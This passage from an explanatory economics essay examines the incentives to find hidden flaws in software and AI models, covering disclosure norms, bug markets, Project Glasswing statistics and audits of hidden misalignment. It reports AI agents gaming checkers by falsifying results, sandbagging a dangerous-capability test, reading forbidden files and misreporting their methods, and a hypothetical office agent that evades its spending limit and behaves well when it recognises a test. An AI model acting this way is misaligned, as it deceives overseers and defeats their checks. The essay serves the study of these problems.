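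In principle, larger penalties could make up for poor tracing. If one failure in ten came to light, charging the vendor 500 million dollars for each of those would restore socially optimal spending, provided the vendor could pay. No penalty works if nobody ever traces a failure, as with the office agent.

A company that uses an AI agent may face the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the Gordon-Loeb ceiling to such companies, advising them to spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on controls such as human review and automatic cut-offs. To estimate the expected harm, the company needs a record of what its agents did. Without one, according to the paper, it cannot know what its controls are worth. The office agent records the split payments as a settled invoice, so the company needs a record that does not depend on the agent's own account.

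In this model, low spending is not always underinvestment. Suppose a testing method were so weak that halving the probability of failure took 25 million dollars, which makes *a* = 0.00000004. With total losses of 50 million dollars, *avL* would again be 1, and even a developer that cared equally about everyone would spend nothing on the method. Repeating trials that the office agent recognises may be this unproductive. Research on better tests could still be very valuable, but the formula treats *a* as fixed, so it does not measure the value of raising it.

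### A supply chain for AI models

Gordon and Loeb model a firm that makes its decision alone, but companies often build AI products on a model that another company trained. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Its example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots deal with customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it may also give a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then suffers reputational damage or regulatory penalties, and the provider bears neither directly.

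The companies act in four steps, and each chooses what is most profitable given what it expects to happen later.

1. The provider decides how much to invest in the safety of its model, for example by collecting training data.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do itself.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

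The provider has some reason to invest, since it can charge more for a safer model, but bargaining splits the gain between the provider and its customers. Suppose extra work would cost the provider 400 dollars and save each of five agencies 100 dollars in training. The work would save 500 dollars in all, so it is worth doing. But if the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, each fee rises by only 50 dollars. The provider would collect 250 dollars for work that costs 400, so it does not do it.

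In the model, this can lead the provider to invest far less than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own. If the provider's bargaining power is one-half and the effect of its data on the agencies' safety grows with the square root of the amount, it uses a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Usage-based fees lower its investment further. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more investment, but they bargain one at a time, which Tsoy describes as a collective-action problem.

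The agencies tend to invest more in safety training than is best for industry profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain, although much of it is the rivals' loss. With three agencies, moderately similar products and accident costs that halve when safety training doubles, the agencies aim for 29 percent more safety training than would maximise industry profit.

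The level of investment that maximises industry profit may be too low for everybody else. Tsoy also compares the agencies' investment with the level that would maximise profits plus the benefit to customers. With equally similar products, the agencies exceed this level only if there are at least eight of them. Neither comparison directly counts the harm that accidents do to customers. In an appendix, Tsoy adds this harm and finds that it can raise or lower the optimal investment. Preventing accidents reduces harm per sale, but it also lowers the agencies' costs, so they sell more and expose more people to the accidents that remain.

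In another appendix, the provider is liable for accidents. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes neither investment nor profits, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Additional liability can raise investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable. It may lower investment if further training would prevent few of the accidents.

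The formula for accident costs has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. If the provider does no extra safety work, an agency's accident cost per sale is *C* / (*k* + 1)^*β*, where *k* is the agency's own safety training, *C* is the cost at *k* = 0 and *β* describes how quickly training reduces the cost. Tsoy derives the formula differently, from *scaling laws*, the observed regularities in how a model's errors decline as developers train it on more data.

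For this reason the model covers lower-impact errors that scaling laws can describe, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Hidden alignment flaws fit the model poorly even when the stakes are modest, because it assumes that more safety training always reduces accidents. Training may instead have taught the office agent to stay within its limits only where someone might be checking. The model also assumes that the agencies pay for their accidents. If accident costs halve when training doubles and only one accident in ten is traced to an agency, its target for safety training falls by about two-thirds, so the problem of tracing remains.

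### Evidence on AI developers

Bengio and colleagues argue, without a formal model, that private companies generally have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. One of their examples is non-consensual AI-generated intimate imagery, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Harms are especially hard to trace when responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that builds an application on the model, the company that deploys the application and the user. Competition can also make governments hesitate to impose safety measures if they think other countries will not.

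These are reasons to expect underinvestment, but when Bengio and colleagues discuss them, they do not estimate how much developers spend on safety or how much they should. They also report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which is some evidence against underinvestment. But they find only limited evidence on whether such measures work in the long term, and they say it is an open question how far companies keep their voluntary commitments.

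The numbers needed for the Gordon-Loeb calculation are also missing. Bengio and colleagues report a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks, and on how much safeguards reduce them in real use. They also report too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge how well current practices work.

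## How hidden software flaws are found

A flaw hurts its vendor only after somebody has found it, which can take years. In 2012 the developers of musl, a library of basic functions that many small Linux systems use, changed what it returns when it fails to process a password. Weeks later they made it refuse very long passwords, which could tie up a computer. In 2016 the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, changed its login check so that attackers could no longer learn which accounts existed. Each change was sensible, but together they created a vulnerability, because on some systems OpenSSH accepted overlong passwords for accounts that should have accepted no password.

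About ten years later, according to Hackaday (2026), a researcher found the flaw by building OpenSSH in many different ways and trying some 17,600 unusual logins on each build. One kind of build responded differently from the rest. Ordinary users had almost no chance of noticing the flaw, since hardly anybody types a password hundreds of characters long.

### What each finder gains

The researcher published the flaw and the developers released a fix. A criminal who found it first would have kept quiet, because an exploit is worth most while nobody is defending against it. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, added 884 vulnerabilities to its list of those known to have been used in attacks (VulnCheck, 2026). Of the vulnerabilities it newly linked to ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays), 56.4 percent began as zero-days, meaning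 attackers exploited them before a fix was available.

Independent researchers who find flaws earn fees, prizes and a reputation that helps them get work. The router company would have saved only 5,000 dollars by finding the missing password check itself, so an attacker hoping to collect a ransom had far more reason to look for it.

Someone who finds a flaw and does not want to attack anybody can sell it. Some buyers are intelligence agencies, which need vulnerabilities to get into their targets' devices. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* points out that criminals can exploit the same vulnerabilities until they are patched. Other buyers want to defend against the flaws. Anderson and Moore describe two such firms, iDefense and TippingPoint, that were openly buying vulnerabilities by 2006. The firms told the vendor and their own subscribers at the same time, so subscribers could block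 attacks before anyone else. Anderson and Moore think this creates a bad incentive, since such a firm could make its service more valuable by leaking flaws that hurt non-subscribers.

A market in flaws could also supply some of the information that software buyers lack. If an exploit for one router sells for 50,000 dollars and one for another sells for 5,000, the first router is probably harder to break into. But iDefense and TippingPoint did not publish their prices. The economist Rainer Böhme proposed paired contracts, one that pays out if somebody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date and one that pays out if nobody does. If the first contract pays 100 dollars and trades at 30, traders put the chance of a discovery at about 30 percent. The price reflects only the chance of discovery, so a program whose flaws nobody could find would look as safe as a program without any.

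Vendors can also offer a *bug bounty*, a payment to outsiders who report vulnerabilities in their products. Hacking contests work similarly. Pwn2Own, for example, has historically paid 20,000 dollars for one flaw that lets an ordinary account take full control of a Linux computer. Anderson and Moore report a common criticism that paying for flaws attracts people who would otherwise never have searched, so more flaws become known. Whether this is bad depends on whether searching for flaws improves security.

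### The 90-day convention

In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher who finds a flaw and wants it fixed tells the vendor privately, then publishes the details after a fixed time. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which tells attackers about the flaw before a patch exists, and telling only the vendor, which may be in no hurry to fix it.

Researchers usually publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if the vendor releases one early, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Suppose a researcher finds a router flaw on 1 March and reports it to the manufacturer the same day. If the company does nothing, the researcher publishes on 30 May, and customers learn that the company left them exposed. If the company releases a patch on 31 March, the researcher publishes around 15 May, which gives households about six weeks to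 install it. Researchers shorten the timetable when attackers are already using the flaw.

A disclosure deadline works only if the researcher can show the public convincing evidence of the flaw, because a vendor could ignore a warning that nobody else could check.

### Whether searching helps

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the computer security consultant Eric Rescorla (2004) questioned whether searching for flaws did any good. He reasoned that if searching removed flaws before criminals could find them, software should be getting noticeably better, but he did not find a substantial improvement. As Anderson and Moore summarise his argument, removing one flaw from a program with very many makes little difference to the chance that an attacker will find another.

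If an attacker's search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others, the chance that it finds at least one of a program's *n* flaws is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Flaws in the program | Chance that the attacker finds one | Chance after somebody removes one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.23% | 63.19% |
| 100 | 9.52% | 9.43% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.90% |

Removing a flaw lowers the attacker's chance of success by less than a thousandth in the worst program and by a tenth in the best.

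Disclosure can also help attackers, who often work out an exploit from a patch or security notice. In mid-October 2026, for example, Linux developers fixed a serious flaw that attackers could exploit remotely without logging in. At the end of the month, two major Linux distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still preparing their versions of the fix. By then the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had seen traffic that looked like a search for vulnerable machines. His scans found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature. Hackaday had not yet seen mass exploitation.

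In an email exchange about the paper, Rescorla argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, it causes no break-ins until attackers find it again or someone else discloses it. The value of disclosure therefore depends on how often people find the same flaw independently. One correspondent objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla conceded that the question was open and had received too little study. Another correspondent argued that the main benefit of disclosure comes later, when security specialists learn from each flaw how to prevent similar ones, and that counting the remaining flaws would not measure this benefit.

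A year later, Ozment (2005) found in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that people are likely to rediscover vulnerabilities. He also estimated how fast the supply of flaws in an operating system runs down, but his later study with Schechter, which used more data, found that the decline began later and was slower. According to Ozment's note, the system was OpenBSD, although Anderson and Moore's review names the related FreeBSD.

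RAND, an American research institute, later studied zero-days that people had kept private. According to its press release, quoted by the security company Flashpoint, an average of 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. The chance that somebody else would find the same flaw was about 5.7 percent a year, and RAND concluded that disclosing a flaw may provide only modest protection.

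A low yearly rate adds up, though. Suppose criminals would do 500,000 dollars of damage if they found the router flaw while it was secret, while disclosing it with a patch would lead to 50,000 dollars of damage on routers whose owners are slow to install it. Secrecy then leads to less damage on average only while the chance of rediscovery is below 10 percent. At 5.7 percent a year, that chance passes 10 percent after about 22 months and reaches a third after 6.9 years. Disclosure therefore makes more sense for software that people will use for a decade than for software they will soon replace. RAND's rate counts any second finder, including harmless ones, which makes secrecy look riskier than it is, but flaws that experts kept for years may be unusually hard to find, which would make secrecy look safer than it is.

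Rescorla set aside the common argument that disclosure embarrasses vendors into writing better software, writing that there was no good data for it and some anecdotal evidence against it. Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure sped up fixes, even as attacks increased. This partly answers Rescorla by showing that vendors respond to exposure, although fixing a known flaw faster is a smaller change than shipping fewer flaws. Anderson and Moore's review reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it does not settle whether the faster fixes outweighed the additional attacks.

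### What AI changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held the model back from general release because people could use it to attack software. The organisations used it to search their own code for flaws, and Anthropic ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

By late May the model had produced 23,019 findings in open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) valid and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard covering findings of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) quoted its May figures on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives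 the figures for 2 November.

| Open-source findings, all severities | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produced, counted before anyone checked it. In these five months, the models added about 28 candidates for every additional patch.

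In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the findings had led to a patch, and that Anthropic asked people to trust it while withholding details. Anthropic has since made the details easier to check by publishing a ledger with a code for each finding it has reported or plans to report. It computes each code from the text of its report, so when it later releases the report, readers can confirm that it hasn't been altered.

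Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes a November tally of the ledger by Patrick Garrity, a security researcher at VulnCheck. He counted 7,349 entries. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn left 5,276. The ledger listed 217 of these as fixed (4.1 percent of the 5,276 and 0.6 percent of all candidates). Another 4,866, or 92 percent, had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix, and 193 were still waiting. Garrity's treatment of the 5,276 as validated flaws is too generous, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without a review by an outside firm.

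The dashboard's 629 patches are almost three times the ledger's 217. Garrity (2026) noticed a similar gap in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* in September, when the figures were 421 and 202. Between the two counts, the dashboard gained 208 patches and the ledger gained 15. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends, which might explain some of the difference.

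Garrity also doubts the quality of the findings. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. cURL is only one project, and perhaps an unusually well-examined one, but its results suggest that multiplying 37,966 by 94.2 percent could overstate the number of real flaws.

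Anthropic says the pace is slow because people have to check the findings. In early October it said it had more than 29,000 candidates, had manually reviewed about 6,000, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By 2 November the number of candidates had grown by almost 9,000, while outside firms had reviewed 6,376 in total, which fits this explanation. Volunteers then have to write the patches, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic describes the same lag in earlier work on the Firefox browser. While its researchers were confirming and reporting a first vulnerability, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

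Companies that search their own code avoid much of this delay, since they don't need anyone else's agreement to fix it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities among Glasswing partners between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of partners, and outsiders cannot check it as they can check the ledger.

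Finding flaws has also become cheaper. In October, OpenAI reported that an automated run on the core of Linux had produced 948 working exploits for about 1.2 million dollars, or roughly 1,279 dollars each. The Pwn2Own prize for a comparable flaw is about sixteen times that. A prize also has to cover a researcher's failed attempts and profit, so the cost may have fallen by less than that.

These changes affect both halves of Rescorla's argument. Cheap searching could let developers remove flaws by the hundred instead of one at a time. In the example above, removing 500 of 1,000 flaws would lower the attacker's chance of success from 63 to 39 percent. So far, however, the 629 patches average fewer than one for each of the 680 projects. Rediscovery is probably also becoming more common. Garrity found that somebody had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. During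 OpenAI's ten-day run, other contributors patched more than 100 other Linux flaws of the same general kind. If the chance of rediscovery rose to 20 percent a year, it would take less than six months for silence about the router flaw to become more harmful than disclosure.

Attackers do not yet seem to have benefited much. Open Source Security (2026), a podcast on which Garrity discussed VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year, reported that far more vulnerabilities were being published than before, but that the number attackers used was not growing. Garrity takes this as a sign of hype. It could also mean that defenders reached the important flaws first. The counts are consistent with either explanation.

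### Why software flaws come to light

The people who search for software flaws do not need to be public-spirited. Criminals do it for ransom money, researchers for bounties, security firms for subscribers, and AI companies for publicity and customers. These rewards do not depend on whether the vendor is willing to look for flaws itself. A careless vendor even attracts searchers, because its flaws are easier to find.

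People can pay for reports of software flaws because they can check them. In the Firefox case, one researcher confirmed the first bug on a separate machine running the latest version of the browser, and two colleagues then confirmed it too. A bounty programme can test a claim the same way before it pays, and a maintainer can repeat the test after patching to see whether the flaw is gone. This works because a vulnerable program responds to the same input in the same way, regardless of who sends it or why. The office agent responds differently when it recognises a test, so a customer who reported the split payments might not be able to make the agent repeat them for the developer.

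Flaws that searches miss can still become known when attackers use them, because an attack like the one on the bookshop leaves traceable traffic. Quiet use leaves much less to find. RAND's average of 6.9 years shows how long a flaw can stay private when those who know about it are careful. The router flaw became known because its finder wanted money quickly and needed forty thousand routers to get it. If he had used it only to read one household's mail, the flaw might still be there.

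## Who looks for hidden misalignment in AI models

Hidden alignment flaws would come to light the way the router's flaw did only if somebody outside the developer gained from finding them.

Many people attack AI models, often by *jailbreaking*, which means wording a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreaker succeeds once the model obeys him. Thousands of jailbreakers could therefore show that the office agent's refusals are weak without learning what it does with a late invoice when nobody is watching.

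A criminal might still stumble on that flaw. Suppose a forger sends one firm ten false invoices and notices that the agent pays only the ones due at midnight. He would tell nobody, but his thefts would mount up until someone investigated. So a flaw that hands money to strangers has something like an attacker, whose thefts can lead to its discovery. If a model slightly favoured its own maker's products, only the maker would benefit, and it would have no reason to complain.

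### Others who might profit

A rival developer would win customers if it could show that the office agent cheats, and it has the staff and computers to look for cheating. But unless the maker cooperates, the rival can only use the agent as a customer does. The rival also trains its own models by similar methods, so buyers who believed the accusation might start to doubt the rival's product too.

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and buys them back more cheaply if the price falls. On a position of 10 million dollars, a 5 percent fall would bring in 500,000 dollars, which would pay for a lot of searching for hidden misalignment. But the short seller profits only if the developer's shares trade publicly and the finding frightens investors. The breaches that moved share prices in Anderson and Moore's review had already leaked people's data, whereas the office agent's accounts balance,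 so investors would see no comparable harm.

Journalists expose AI misbehaviour, but mostly the kind that is easy to show. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined about 320 incidents from a public database that relies heavily on media reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 percent of them and misinformation 15 percent. The researchers warn that the database over-represents newsworthy events. A reporter could learn of a hidden flaw from a developer's employee, but only if the developer had already found it.

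Insurers see many firms' losses, so they are better placed to spot patterns than any single customer. One firm might blame a forger for a false invoice, but an insurer with two hundred such claims might notice that most came from firms using the same AI office agent, and that no manager had approved the payments. The insurer would have to record which agent each firm used, and it would still miss flaws that never lead to a claim.

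The model might also report itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have secret habits and found that they often confessed when asked directly, but seldom did after further training against confession. Adjusting the models' internal activity to make them more honest often led them to admit to misbehaviour they did not have. A developer would therefore need other evidence before acting on a confession.

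### The Misalignment Bounty

A prize can give people a reason to look for misalignment when they would otherwise gain nothing from finding it. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, offered one from 5 August to 9 September 2025. Each contestant submitted a prompt, a description and a sealed software environment in which an AI agent would misbehave. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers ran an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, used a language model to screen the logs, and then examined all the entries themselves. They judged entries by eight criteria. The behaviour had to be new, plausible and within the reach of current or near-future AI. It also had to cause real harm and arise without a contrived prompt, and the story had to be clear to non-experts and likely to spread.

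Palisade received 295 entries and awarded prizes to nine. The top prize was $1,000, and the nine prizes totaled $3,750, less than a fifth of what Pwn2Own has paid for a single Linux flaw.

In one winning entry, the agent had to compare three algorithms and get a high score from an automatic checker. It measured running times of 0.5, 2.5 and 0.7 seconds. It read the checker's code, saw that the checker rewarded a large gap between the first algorithm and the third, and reported the third time as 5.21 seconds instead of 0.7. The report scored 100 out of 100, and a client reading it would have seen nothing wrong. In another entry, the agent learned that a score of nine or ten on a test of dangerous skills would block its release, and deliberately got two of the ten questions wrong.

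The prompts often pushed the agent towards cheating. Two winning entries gave it 120 seconds to guess a number between one and a million, and told it only whether each guess was right. At one guess per second, an honest agent had about one chance in 8,000. The prompt also said that giving up counted as failure and that judges would read only the agent's own account of its method. In one of these entries, the agent found the number in a file it had been told not to read, made one wrong guess for show, and reported that it had searched systematically. The top-prize entry applied less pressure. It asked the agent to solve a puzzle without writing a program. The agent wrote one anyway, then tried to delete a file the game had left marking the attempt as cheating.

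Turtayev and colleagues mark the suggestive wording in the winning prompts, but they did not rerun the entries without it, so its effect is unknown. Contestants could also revise an entry until the agent misbehaved, which the organisers distinguish from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. The method works for agents that misbehave in artificial environments. The office agent would have behaved well in any environment it recognised as a test, so an entry that used it would not have won.

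### What AI vendors accept as a report

Someone who finds a flaw outside a contest needs a vendor willing to accept the report. Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of the 264, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting any vulnerability, while 40 percent paid for reports. Only 18 percent of all the companies had policies that mentioned AI issues. Some of the others may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has patched such flaws although its policy does not mention them.

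Policies that mention AI accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary vulnerabilities. Reports of unauthorised access to data are accepted in all nine mentions. Reports of jailbreaks are accepted in three mentions and excluded in eight, those of harmful or insecure output are accepted in ten and excluded in twelve, and those of invented facts are accepted in one and excluded in six. Misalignment is not among the seventeen types of flaw that Piao and colleagues list.

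Vendors gave five main reasons for excluding AI flaws, and all of them could apply to the office agent.

| Reason for exclusion | Vendors giving it | Possible reply to a report about the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated impact | 8 | The supplier was owed the money and received it |
| Expected behaviour | 7 | Each payment was below 500 dollars |
| Vendor cannot reproduce it | 5 | The agent asks for approval in every trial |
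| Low risk | 4 | It concerned one invoice for 900 dollars |
| Vendor cannot patch it | 2 | No single line of code causes it |

Some vendors are more open to reports. Anthropic's policy invites any reports on "model safety concerns", and OpenAI takes reports about model behaviour through a separate, unpaid channel. The study covers policies up to August 2025, and its authors could not see private bounties or the vendors' own testing.

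### Auditors and planted flaws

Researchers have planted concealed flaws in AI models to test whether auditors who are looking for them can find them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

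The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and analyse the models' internal activity. They classified one model in five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin. Training restored the sandbaggers' full performance after a single correct example, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

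AuditBench used an AI auditor, which made it possible to repeat the search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted fourteen habits, including constant flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each habit and two to train the models not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden habit. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

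The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second AI model to write many text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

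One planted habit, like the office agent's, depended on who seemed to be present. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor identified the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

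These experiments give rough values for *d*, the chance that a test catches a flaw. Suppose one new model in five has a hidden flaw. If an auditor who catches 22 percent of flaws finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 20 percent to about 16. If the auditor catches 58 percent, it falls to about 10. Both figures assume that the auditor never raises a false alarm. AuditBench cannot be used to check that assumption, since every model in it had a planted flaw. False alarms were common in the sandbagging game.

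Nobody knows how well these values apply to flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs may leave clear traces, which would make planted habits easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. Taylor and colleagues give a reason to expect planted habits to be harder to find. Their models learned to underperform without reasoning about it, whereas a model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal this in writing. Nobody has a list of a real model's flaws to check an audit against, so an audit that finds nothing can't be counted as a success or a failure.

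### Models that recognise tests

Auditors face a further problem if a model can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families.

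Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice. The real records they used came from public sources and may differ from any developer's traffic.

Other evidence comes from models that mention, while reasoning, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later Apollo work found that training meant only to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 led it to reason about tests and graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also found that this reasoning increased over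 successive versions of o3, although the newer GPT-5.5 did no more of it than the late versions of o3.

These remarks are an unreliable guide to what a model has noticed. They were extremely rare in the test environments of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which warns that models are probably sometimes aware of being tested without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) detected this awareness in the internal activity of every model it studied. In the Olmo models, whose intermediate versions are public, it was present before fine-tuning, grew while the models learned from example answers, and then stayed level. A developer may therefore unintentionally produce a model that recognises tests.

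A model that believes it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is, because it may conclude that nothing it does there has real consequences. In some of the Misalignment Bounty's winning entries, the agent may have recognized that its task was a puzzle and acted accordingly.

### Automated researchers

AI models have made it cheap to search software for flaws, so they might also make it cheap to search for flaws in alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that do alignment research for Anthropic at a running cost of about $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours and tried to reduce ten known failures in small models, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistakes. They proposed training methods,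 tried each for about half an hour, and kept whatever improved the scores on public tests.

Human researchers had offered ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one in all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

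The research agents do not look for new failures. Chen and colleagues say that the agents have nothing to improve against without a test for a failure, and they list unknown or rare failures among the main gaps in their approach. The office agent already has a perfect score on its developer's tests, so the research agents would have nothing to work on. The suggested remedies include a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test that the model cannot easily recognise, but somebody must find the examples first. Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict new failures from how developers trained earlier models and what went wrong with them, which would at least help auditors decide where to look.

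Automated researchers also need supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. That count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### What an auditor would need

A researcher can buy a router and take it apart, but an auditor who buys the office agent's services sees only its outputs. The most effective technique in the sandbagging game required training the model, which an outsider can do only if the developer allows it. Unless a law requires audits, access depends on the developer's goodwill. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers in July 2026 had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, often through a single usage-capped connection shared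 with other testers. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

Some testers want access earlier, during training. That same month, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. An audit just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

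Pay is low for the work involved. At 150 dollars an hour, the 240 hours of the sandbagging game would have cost 36,000 dollars, almost ten times the Misalignment Bounty's entire prize money, and the auditors still misjudged three of the five models. Axios reports that zero-days cost 50,000 to 100,000 dollars each, because governments bid for them. Few buyers would pay that much to learn that an office agent splits invoices at night, since they could use the information only to choose another agent. Prizes for flaws also encourage auditors to contrive scenarios, and auditors paid by the developer have a reason not to embarrass it.

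An auditor also has to convince people who didn't see the behaviour. If a model's behaviour varies, the evidence would be how often the behaviour occurs. For example, an auditor might report that the agent split payments in 60 of 200 simulated offices where nobody was logged in, and in 2 of 200 where the manager was online. Anyone with the same simulated offices could repeat the count, just as Palisade's sealed environments make its contest entries repeatable. If the agent recognised the simulations, the auditor would need records from real offices, which belong to the customers.

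Finally, the auditor and the developer would have to agree on what counts as a flaw. Splitting the invoice kept the office agent technically within its 500-dollar limit, so its developer could call this expected behaviour, though an accountant would call it evasion. A developer could settle such cases in advance by publishing the rules its model should follow, along with their purpose. The difficulty arose even in AuditBench, where the researchers had planted the quirks that auditors were meant to find. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their original model already had, so an auditor might report a troubling habit that nobody had planted, and that guess would be scored as wrong.

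## Open-source software that everyone used and few paid for

The router company could at least have paid for a security review from its sales. Much of the code inside commercial products is *open source*, meaning its authors publish it for anyone to read, change and reuse, usually free of charge. Economists call something that everyone can use without paying a *public good*, and each user is tempted to let others pay for it.

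### A thousand firms and one audit

Suppose a thousand firms use the same free program, and an audit costing 100,000 dollars would save each of them 1,000 dollars. Together they would save a million dollars, ten times the cost. But a firm that bought the audit alone would lose 99,000 dollars, so no firm does. If all thousand split the bill, each would pay 100 dollars and come out 900 ahead. A firm that stayed out would still save the full 1,000, and the others would each pay about ten cents more.

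One large user can solve the problem. A cloud company that stood to save 150,000 dollars from the audit would pay for it alone, and the thousand smaller firms would benefit for free.

A system's reliability depends on how people's efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases: *total effort*, in which everyone's work adds up; *weakest link*, in which only the smallest contribution counts; and *best effort*, in which only the largest counts. In the model, each party works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it adds to that party's own expected gain.

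Writing code is mostly a weakest-link task. Testing and code review are closer to total-effort tasks, since each extra reviewer, for example, adds some chance of spotting a mistake. Best-effort tasks are those that one expert can do for everybody, such as building a testing tool.

Suppose a hundred firms each gain 25,000 dollars if a program works safely. A day's work costs 1,000 dollars, and *x* days of work that count give the program an *x* / (*x* + 1) chance of working safely.

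| How efforts combine | Work it fits | If each firm decides alone | Best for all the firms |
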